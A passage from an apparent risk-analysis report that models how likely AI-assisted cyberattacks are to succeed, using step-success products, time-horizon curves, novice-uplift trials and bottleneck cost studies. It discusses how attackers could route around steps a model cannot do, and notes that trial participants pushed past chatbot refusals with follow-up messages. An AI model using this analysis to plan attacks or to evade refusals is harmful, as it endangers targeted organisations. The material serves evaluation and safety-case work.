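The distinction between slips and misunderstandings applies to AI agents too. Suppose that half of an agent's errors are slips, of which it catches and fixes 90% on review, and the other half are misunderstandings that it never catches. One review then fixes 45% of all errors (v = 0.45). A second review raises v only to 0.495, because the misunderstandings remain. It would raise v to 0.70 if it had a 45% chance of fixing each remaining error. A second agent built on the same model may miss the same misunderstandings. A failing test or a person with different knowledge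 is more likely to expose them.

Nuclear analysts limit recovery credit out of caution, since too little credit makes an accident look more likely than it is. In an attack model, the attacker is the one who recovers, so too little credit makes the attack look less likely to succeed than it is. Copying the nuclear limits into an attack model would therefore understate the danger, as would copying the minimum probability of human error that *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* sets for another nuclear method.

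Measuring v would be better than borrowing rules for it. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, used simulator records to count operators' errors and how many the operators or their colleagues corrected. Evaluators could do the same with transcripts of AI agents, keeping separate counts of the errors the agent corrected and those a person corrected.

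### A person and an AI sharing the steps

An attacker can take over the steps where an AI agent is weakest. If a skilled person raises the success rate of step C from 0.5 to 0.95, the end-to-end probability rises from 0.23 to 0.43.

The person could instead let the agent attempt C and step in only after a failure. If every failure is visible and the person fixes 95% of them, the end-to-end probability is 0.44, and the person does half as much work at C. If half of the failures are silent, the probability drops to 0.33, and the person would do better to carry out the step from the start.

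Automated tools can't yet reliably show a person where an agent needs help. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading AI models as judges, and each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of software and computer-use runs. Duan and colleagues built a tool to predict which errors an agent would leave unrepaired. It identified between 59% and 75% of those errors, depending on the model that made them.

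The AI can also fill a gap in a person's skills. Suppose a novice matches the success rates of the chain A to E at every step except C, where the novice succeeds only 2% of the time. Alone, the novice completes the chain with probability 0.009. An AI that succeeds at C half the time raises this to 0.227, about 25 times as high. But if the novice also succeeds only 2% of the time at D and gets no help there, the probability is still below 0.01.

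Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour security competition in which people supervised teams of AI agents. About 73% of the 120 AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams registered as either AI or human-only, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The comparison also included no unsupervised agents, so it can't be used to measure how much the people supervising the AI teams contributed.

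### Trials with novices

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial of AI help for less skilled attackers (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). AISI commissioned the study. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, attempted security challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots, and half had no AI.

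Most differences in whole-chain completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder chains.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. If success rates on the later steps stay the same, increasing the number of people who pass the first steps increases the number who finish in the same proportion. But when almost nobody passes the later steps, a trial of this size can't detect even a doubling in the number of finishers. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

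A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found that 38 novices got nearly one step further on average with AI-written code. The average doesn't show how many more would finish, since an extra step near the beginning raises it as much as the last step does.

A biology trial found a similar gap between single steps and complete success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks, half with AI and the internet and half with the internet alone. The AI group had a higher success rate at 16 of 17 steps. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that only 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or about four people compared with five. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a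 substantial effect in either direction. The results at the 16 steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people attempted all of them.

RAND's trial tested chatbots, which leave the person to carry out every action and notice every failure. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands itself, using newer models. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people helped only when a process got stuck.

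The follow-up concluded that novices could now do the same, but this is an inference because no novices took part. The inference is convincing for these undefended targets because the remaining human work required so little skill. The comparison can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting the AI act on its own. One model also had an easier task because it used progress left by a different model.

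### What a test of the AI alone omits

A test without human help counts some runs as failures that a person could have rescued by repairing an error or taking over a step. The resulting estimate is too low for an attacker who knows when to intervene, since that attacker can leave the agent alone wherever it does better unaided. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 30% of runs and succeeds in the rest, and even an unskilled person could rescue the stuck runs by restarting a process. The test would measure a 70% success rate, although the agent and the person together would always succeed. Expert best-of-N tries to discount a person's help, but if real attackers would have the same help, the estimate should include it.

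The estimate can be too high for a novice who has to carry out the AI's advice. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an account of the biology trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Yet novices in the trial with access to models of that generation didn't complete the workflow more often than those without. The AI's advice helps only if the novice asks the right questions, recognises wrong answers and can do the physical work. Tests with the safeguards switched off also leave out the refusals that slowed participants in RAND's trial.

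## Predicting success from task length

When nobody has a reliable list of an attack's steps, an analyst can treat the whole attack as one task and predict its chance of success from its length, measured as the time a skilled person would need. A longer task gives an AI agent more chances to fail, so the agent's success rate should be lower. Results from other tasks can show how fast that rate falls as tasks get longer.

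Most of the data come from METR. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

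### The half-life model

The simplest curve comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, imagines a task made of many equal steps that are all necessary and independent. If each step takes a person time d and the agent passes it with probability q, a task of length t has t/d steps, and the agent completes it with probability

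S(t) = q^(t/d)

Let T be the 50% horizon. Then q^(T/d) = 1/2, and substituting this into the first formula gives

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

The step length d no longer appears, so it doesn't matter whether we count an hour's work as one step or as sixty. The hazard rate is constant, as in radioactive decay, and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

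Ord fitted this curve to METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A computer could score every task, and none involved interacting with other agents. For six AI agents, Ord judged without a formal comparison that the half-life curve fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

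The constant-hazard model clearly did not fit the human results. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4% and the mismatch is much larger than Ord thought. This may be because people are better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also points out that the human results combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

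### Hamilton's reanalysis

In a blog post in January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1). If the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in the half-life model. The hazard falls with time if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. With k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

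Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. It ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and was 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but k was not clearly related to model size. AI progress therefore seems to have stretched the curve without changing its shape. This agrees with METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Ord notes in the Forethought version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that all horizons grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every point.

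In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate probably isn't constant, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The agreement across models is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models attempted largely the same tasks, and a peculiarity of those tasks would affect all of them.

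The half-life model may still suit other kinds of work. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 50 mathematical programming problems, sorted into six groups by human solving time. For the median of 22 AI configurations, the half-life curve explained 92% of the variation in success rates between groups. However, they had to drop groups with no successes, and they didn't try a Weibull curve. They also note that these problems usually depend on one mathematical insight rather than a long chain of steps. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the agent is working through the many independent steps in Ord's derivation.

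### A one-hour horizon

METR's own curve is log-logistic, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope that corresponds to b = 0.87, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three curves give these success rates:

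| Task length | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 8% |

The half-life model gives the highest chance of success for short tasks and by far the lowest for long ones. An evaluator who relied on it could dismiss a sixteen-hour attack that has a real chance of success. The exact value of k also matters. When k is 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the chance of success at sixteen hours is 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the chance when k is 0.6.

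The curves also differ in how much danger a better model would add. If the horizon doubles to two hours, the chance of completing a sixteen-hour attack rises 256-fold under the half-life model, to 0.4%. With k = 0.6, it rises only from 2.6% to 9%. A constant hazard therefore means that long attacks stay practically impossible for some time and then become feasible quite suddenly, with less warning than under a falling hazard.

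### Why the hazard rate might fall

One explanation is that agents may make fewer fatal mistakes in the third hour of a task than in the first, because by then they have understood the problem and set up their tools.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the longer an agent has lasted, the more likely it is that its task is an easy one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 21% of four-hour tasks (the average of 0.8^4 and 0.2^4). The four-hour figure is almost the same as the Weibull curve gives, although the hazard rate of each task is constant. The same happens when some targets are weak and others strong. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

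METR's data can't easily separate these explanations, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The fitted hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and Hamilton acknowledges that the data hardly distinguish a task's length from its difficulty. For example, the extra hours in a long task might contain more routine work.

Repeated runs show that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all agree only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 26 AI models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If task length were all that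 mattered and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This is good evidence that some of the fall in the hazard rate comes from differences between tasks, though agents may also become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Errors in the task lengths probably contribute too. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Such errors mix up some short and long tasks, which flattens the curve and makes k look lower than it is. When METR tried to correct for this, the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 changed, which implies a rise in k from about 0.5 to about 0.66. The correction is very uncertain, but measurement error seems to account for only some of the apparent fall.

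### What this means for a particular attack

An attacker who has picked a target needs to know the chance of success against that target. For an attack that would take a human four hours, the table uses the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 for agents that settle in, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks for the other explanation.

| | Agents settle in | Tasks differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all targets | 20% | 21% |
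| An easy target | 20% | 41% |
| A hard target | 20% | 0.2% |
| A fresh agent takes over every hour | 6% | 21% |
| At least one success in ten attempts at one target | 90% | 51% |

A company can use the average if agents become less likely to fail at each step as a task goes on, because all targets are then alike. If the tasks instead differ in difficulty, the average describes hardly any company, and finding out which kind of target the company is would be far more useful than refining the curve.

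The fourth row assumes that a fresh agent has to get used to the task again, so four one-hour stretches succeed with probability 0.5^4, or 6%. On that assumption, forcing the attacker to restart with a fresh agent would be a good defence, even if the new agent kept the access already gained. If the hazard falls only because tasks differ, changing agents has no effect. Prepared starts raise the same problem, because an agent placed in the middle of an attack may do worse than one that worked its way there. The test would then make the later steps look harder than they are.

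Under either explanation, an attacker who succeeds in the first hour has about a 41% chance of completing the other three, compared with 12.5% under the half-life model. But if tasks differ in difficulty, that 41% is a weighted average of a 51% chance on easy targets and a less than 1% chance on hard ones.

Evaluators could find out which explanation is right by running the same long task many times and recording when each run goes irreparably wrong. If the hazard rate fell during the task, that would suggest that agents become more reliable as they work, unless random differences made some runs easier from the start.

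### Disagreement in the tails

Hamilton's comparison of the Weibull and log-logistic curves was inconclusive. Each curve fitted better for seven AI models, and the log-logistic fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. METR also used both curves to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the two curves had similar errors. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model.

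The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ greatly at very high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. This ratio depends heavily on the fitted slopes. With the values in the one-hour example, the 99% horizon is 3 seconds under the Weibull and 18 seconds under the log-logistic, a factor of six. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

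Both curves may be wrong for very short tasks. AI agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, so one of METR's alternative curves caps the success rate at 99.5%. With that cap, there is no 99.9% horizon. These occasional failures also distort the rest of the curve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

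The gap is even wider for attacks much longer than the horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 1.8% chance of completing a hundred-hour attack under the log-logistic curve and a 0.0017% chance under the Weibull curve, which is about a thousand times lower. Fitting either curve to shorter tasks can't show which estimate is closer to the true probability.

A smooth curve may also be wrong for tasks of medium length. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but beyond that difficulty rises with length again. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A flexible curve that allowed for this predicted new results better than METR's standard curve.

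### Horizon data from 2026

By early 2026, the best AI models were completing most of METR's tasks, which left little data on the task lengths at which their success rates drop. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. For a 24-hour attack, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives an 18% chance of success if the horizon is 5.3 hours and 69% if it is 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.

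According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) adds much longer tasks and finds that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If we take this as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the choice of curve makes little difference for a 20-hour attack, with predicted success rates of 63% to 71%. For an attack needing 400 hours of human work, the half-life model gives 0.1%, the Weibull curve 6% and the log-logistic 12%. We would need results on tasks well beyond the horizon to know which curve predicts best.

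AISI's cybersecurity data are closer to the subject but cover shorter tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If we extend this to a four-hour attack, the half-life model gives a 3.5% chance of success, the log-logistic curve 28% and the Weibull curve 32%. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor basis for judging longer attacks unless we know the shape of the curve.

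AISI's tasks are too short to reveal that shape for later models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. These results show that the models can do long cyber tasks, but not how quickly their success rates fall beyond 12 hours. Solving six out of six is also consistent with a model that can solve only about 61% of similar tasks, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%.

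### Measuring the length of an attack

A length-based prediction can also be wrong because the human completion times behind it are inaccurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With k = 0.6, this would change the 20% chance of completing a four-hour attack to between 7% and 38%. Such errors have much less effect on the rate at which horizons double.

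The analyst should time the attack the way the evaluators timed their tasks. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so an estimate based on someone who already knows the target would make the attack look too short. The analyst should also leave out work the attacker can divide into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. For example, if an attacker has to search a thousand machines for one password, each extra machine adds work and may even add a chance of success.

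Horizons measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but even a 3.3-fold gap would greatly change the predicted probability that an attack succeeds.

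Even with a correct horizon, the estimate can be too high if one short step is unusually hard. Suppose a four-hour attack includes a ten-minute step that the agent passes only 1% of the time. The agent's chance of completing the whole attack is at most 1%, but the Weibull curve for a one-hour horizon gives 20%. An analyst who knows of such a step should use its measured success rate and apply the curve only to the rest of the attack.

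## Weakest-link and compensatory rules

A weakest-link rule bases an attack's chance of success on its hardest step alone, while a compensatory rule allows a high success rate at one step to make up for a low rate at another. Multiplying the success rates of the steps falls between the two, because every step affects the result but a rate of zero at any step makes the attack impossible.

For the chain A to E, three ways of combining the same five rates give very different numbers:

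| Rule | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | The success rate at C, and the most that the end-to-end probability can be |
| Mean | 0.76 | The average share of steps passed, if the attacker tries all five whatever happens |
| Product | 0.227 | The end-to-end probability, if the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each |

The mean is not the probability of completing the chain. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0 also have a mean of 0.76, but nobody can complete that chain. For five independent steps with this mean, the end-to-end probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 (0.76^5), and it is highest when all five rates are equal. The mean also rises if the analyst lists more easy steps. Adding five steps that always succeed raises it from 0.76 to 0.88 but doesn't change the minimum or the product.

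### When the hardest step decides

The minimum is nearly right when one step is hard and the others almost always succeed. If C has a success rate of 0.1 and the other four steps have 0.99 each, the product is 0.096. For independent steps, the product is the minimum multiplied by the chance of passing all the other steps. In the original chain that chance is 0.454, so the minimum is more than twice the product.

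When several steps have middling success rates, the minimum greatly overstates the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Five independent steps at 0.6 have a minimum of 0.6 but a product of 0.078. The minimum can also rank attacks in the wrong order. A chain with one step at 0.5 and four at 0.99 has a lower minimum than the five steps at 0.6, but it is about six times as likely to succeed.

The minimum can also underestimate the attack's chance of success if there is another way past the hard step. Suppose that C has a success rate of 0.1, the other steps each have a rate of 0.99, and a second, independent way past C works half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.53, more than five times the minimum.

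The minimum is the natural rule for combining the capacities of different steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps with a "Leontief structure", meaning that the scarcest input limits the output. A criminal group that can break into 50 companies a month but can negotiate with only ten will complete at most ten extortions a month. An AI model that helps only with break-ins adds nothing to that total, while one that takes over the negotiations could raise it to 50. An analyst can therefore use the minimum to estimate how many attacks a group can carry out, but still needs the product of the steps' success rates to estimate the chance that each attack succeeds.

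### Where an improvement helps most

Under the product rule, raising any one step's rate by 10% raises the end-to-end probability by 10%. Equal absolute gains have unequal effects. If P is the end-to-end probability, adding g to step i's rate pi adds

g · P / pi

to the probability, which is largest where pi is smallest. The three rules respond very differently to the same improvements:

| Change | Minimum | Mean | Product |
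|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.227 |
| A rises by 10%, to 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.249 |
| C rises by 10%, to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.249 |
| A rises by 0.1, to 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.252 |
| C rises by 0.1, to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.272 |
| C rises by 0.4, to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.408 |

An AI developer who tracks only the minimum will miss every improvement outside C. Once C passes 0.7, D becomes the weakest step and the minimum stops rising, even though further gains at C still make the attack more likely to succeed. The mean rises by the same amount whether a new model adds 0.1 at A or at C.

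A fixed reduction in one step's success rate also helps defenders most at the step where attackers are least likely to succeed. Lowering C from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the end-to-end probability to 0.181, while lowering A from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts it only to 0.202. Where to spend money also depends on the cost of each reduction, since taking ten points off C may cost much more than taking ten points off A.

### The O-ring model of production

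Economists use the product rule to describe work in which one mistake can ruin everything. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the model after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The name suggests a weakest link, but the formula is a product. A firm has to complete n tasks, and its expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q1 · q2 · … · qn) · n · B

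Here k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output depends on it, and B is the output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and everyone works perfectly. Each q is a worker's skill, defined as the average share of the product's value that remains after the worker has done the task.

A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product one time in 20, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Only the first is a success rate. If five steps of a data theft each have a q of 0.95, multiplying them gives 0.77. This could mean a 77% chance of stealing all the data or a certainty of stealing 77% of it. The expected loss may be the same in both cases, but the probability of a theft differs.

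In the model, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. Suppose AI assistance raises an attacker's success rate at one of five steps from 0.5 to 0.9. If the attacker's success rate at each of the other four steps is 0.9, the end-to-end probability rises by 0.26. If it is 0.5 at each of those steps, the end-to-end probability rises by only 0.025. Both attackers become 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but the more skilled one gains about ten times as many additional successes from the same number of attempts. Kremer shows that, for the same reason, firms with skilled staff bid the most for another skilled worker, so people of similar skill end up working together.

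Small differences in skill also produce large differences in output. If we leave out capital, workers who are about 10.5% better at each of 30 tasks produce 20 times as much. Kremer cites the same ratio for income per head in the United States compared with Bangladesh.

When tasks are done in sequence, a late mistake wastes more work than an early one, so the most skilled workers belong at the end. Suppose an attack has two steps costing $1,000 each, any failure means starting again, and the attacker has two helpers, one for each step, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of success is 0.45 in either order, but each success costs $3,333 on average if the weaker helper goes first and $4,222 if the stronger one does. Two attacks with the same probability of success can therefore differ in how often an attacker can afford to try them.

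Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one. This assumption fits attacks least well, because an attacker who can retry a step independently replaces quality with quantity. Kremer notes that a backup worker reverses the model's logic. If two pilots can each land the plane, the second adds less the better the first is, so it makes sense to pair the best with the worst.

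Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* divides the economy between jobs that follow Kremer's model and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Many attacks probably contain both kinds of work. Searching a thousand machines for a known weakness is close to foolproof, since two slow agents can check as many machines as one agent that is twice as fast. Finding an unknown flaw may require one very capable agent that a hundred weaker ones can't replace.

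### Compensation between steps

Good work at one step can make a later step easier. Suppose that thorough preparation at A raises the success rate at C from 0.5 to 0.7. The end-to-end probability then rises from 0.227 to 0.318, even if A's success rate stays at 0.9. A test that scores A only as pass or fail would show no improvement at A, even though the preparation there caused the gain.

Some rules go further and treat success as a matter of total skill. In a simple version, each step has a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well the attacker performs there, T is the sum of the five scores, and the probability of success is

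P = 1 / (1 + 2^(10 · (4 − T)))

A total of 4 gives an even chance, and each further 0.1 doubles the odds of success, wherever it comes from. If we use the success rates of the chain A to E as scores, the total is 3.8 and the probability is 0.20, close to the product. The two rules soon disagree once the scores change:

| Change to the scores | Product | Total skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 0.20 |
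| A rises by 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.33 |
| C rises by 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.33 |
| A falls by 0.2 and C rises by 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.20 |
| C falls to 0 and the others rise to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The total-skill rule is wrong in the last row if C is necessary, because perfect work elsewhere can't replace C and the correct answer is 0. The rule is more reasonable when the scores describe several qualities of one piece of work. For example, no single quality of a fraudulent message is essential, so a poorly written one may succeed because it is very well timed.

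Compensation also occurs when one route can replace another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, contrasts production that needs all of its inputs together, where a problem with any one of them can greatly reduce output, with goods that people can easily substitute for one another, where the most productive producers matter most. In an attack, the steps along one route resemble the inputs, and the alternative routes resemble the substitutable goods. If an attacker can try only one route, improving a worse one raises the routes' mean success rate but doesn't change the attacker's chance of success unless that route becomes the best.

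### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework for finding the steps of an attack that cost the most. They argue that advanced AI is dangerous mainly because it can sharply lower the cost of steps that used to need a lot of time or expertise. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries.

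The team analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's records of real incidents, and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service. Ten security experts at Google then estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each phase, they estimated how many days a Google security specialist of average skill would need without AI, and what the specialist would have to buy. The team valued the specialist's time at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

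| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These averages come from few cases. The 2020 SolarWinds intrusion alone raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an estimate, which a second expert then reviewed.

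A cost bottleneck differs from a weakest link because the costs of an attack's phases add up, whereas their success rates multiply. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% of its original amount. If AI made reconnaissance free as well, the cost would fall to 45%, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 2.2 times as many attacks. Cost is also a compensatory measure, because an attacker can spend the savings from one phase on more work in another.

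A quick phase can still be the one that stops most attackers. The estimates describe a skilled specialist repeating an attack known to have worked. A phase that takes this specialist one day may be beyond a novice, and an AI that removes it could help the novice more than one that saves months of weaponization. The analysis is therefore better suited to estimating how many more attacks capable groups could carry out than to estimating a beginner's chance of success.

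The team chose its 50 test challenges to cover the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These shares are not step success rates, and they don't translate directly into savings. If the malware challenges it failed are the ones that take specialists longest, solving the other 30% removes much less than 30% of the cost.

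Google still used a version of this method in late 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for the 12 hardest of the original 50 challenges, each of which tests one bottleneck task, and for 13 new ones that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 and none of the 13. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for dangerous cyber capability but was close enough to trigger an early warning.

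In these tests, a model "solved" a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of 10 to 200 attempts. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has an 87% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts and a 10% chance in ten. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model can ever do something, but the result can't be used as a step success rate when multiplying rates across steps. More attempts also make failures more informative. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26% (one-sided 95% confidence), while 200 failures in 200 attempts lower that limit to 1.5%.

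### Arguments from one failed step

AI developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it can't do something an attack requires. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to justify the safety of advanced AI, describes the standard form of this "inability argument". A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists the strategies that could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could also do. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them.

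If the model has to do everything alone, one failed step is enough. With a success rate of 0 at C, the product is 0 however good the model is elsewhere. But an attacker needs only some way past C. If h is the chance of having one, and the other steps keep their rates, the attack succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × h × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.454 · h

If the attacker's success rate without AI were 0.5 at each of the other four steps, the attack would succeed with probability 0.0625 · h. The model therefore makes the attack seven times as likely to succeed for anyone who can get past C, even though it can't do C at all. The argument from one failed step works only if h is close to zero.

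An attacker can get past C by hiring a skilled accomplice, but this adds expense. Demirer and colleagues find that a firm may do best to leave a step to AI even where people are better at it, because this keeps the chain of AI steps unbroken. An attacker can face the same choice. Suppose that each run of the agent costs $100 and a specialist charges $500 to do C, with a success rate of 0.95. At the agent's original rate of 0.5 at C, each success costs $441 without the specialist and $1,067 with one, so the attacker would leave C to the agent. If the agent can't do C at all, hiring the specialist is the only option, which makes each success about 2.4 times as expensive but doesn't prevent the attack.

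Attackers can also buy a missing step. Criminals already sell access to networks they have broken into, so an AI model that can't get into a network may still help a customer who has paid for entry. Under Kremer's model, such purchases should become more attractive as AI improves at the other steps. If a successful attack is worth $10,000 and a seller can guarantee step C, a buyer with the success rates of the chain A to E at the other steps should pay up to about $4,500 for it. A buyer with a rate of 0.5 at each of those steps should pay no more than $625. Improvements in AI can therefore weaken a barrier that the AI can't overcome itself. The price a buyer would pay is lower if the seller may cheat or be an undercover police officer.

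A substitute route avoids the step. The standard argument therefore assumes that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the argument to cyberattacks, requires developers to identify and evaluate the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model's failure on a hard route proves little if an easier one exists. Models can find routes that test designers overlook. Gemini 3 Pro took an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved, although Google's experts judged that the shortcuts made the work only slightly easier.

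Under the template, the tests should also show that an attacker using the model can't do the proxy tasks as well as attackers from the next tier of ability. This is a better standard than failure by the model alone, because a model can help a person with a step it can't complete itself.

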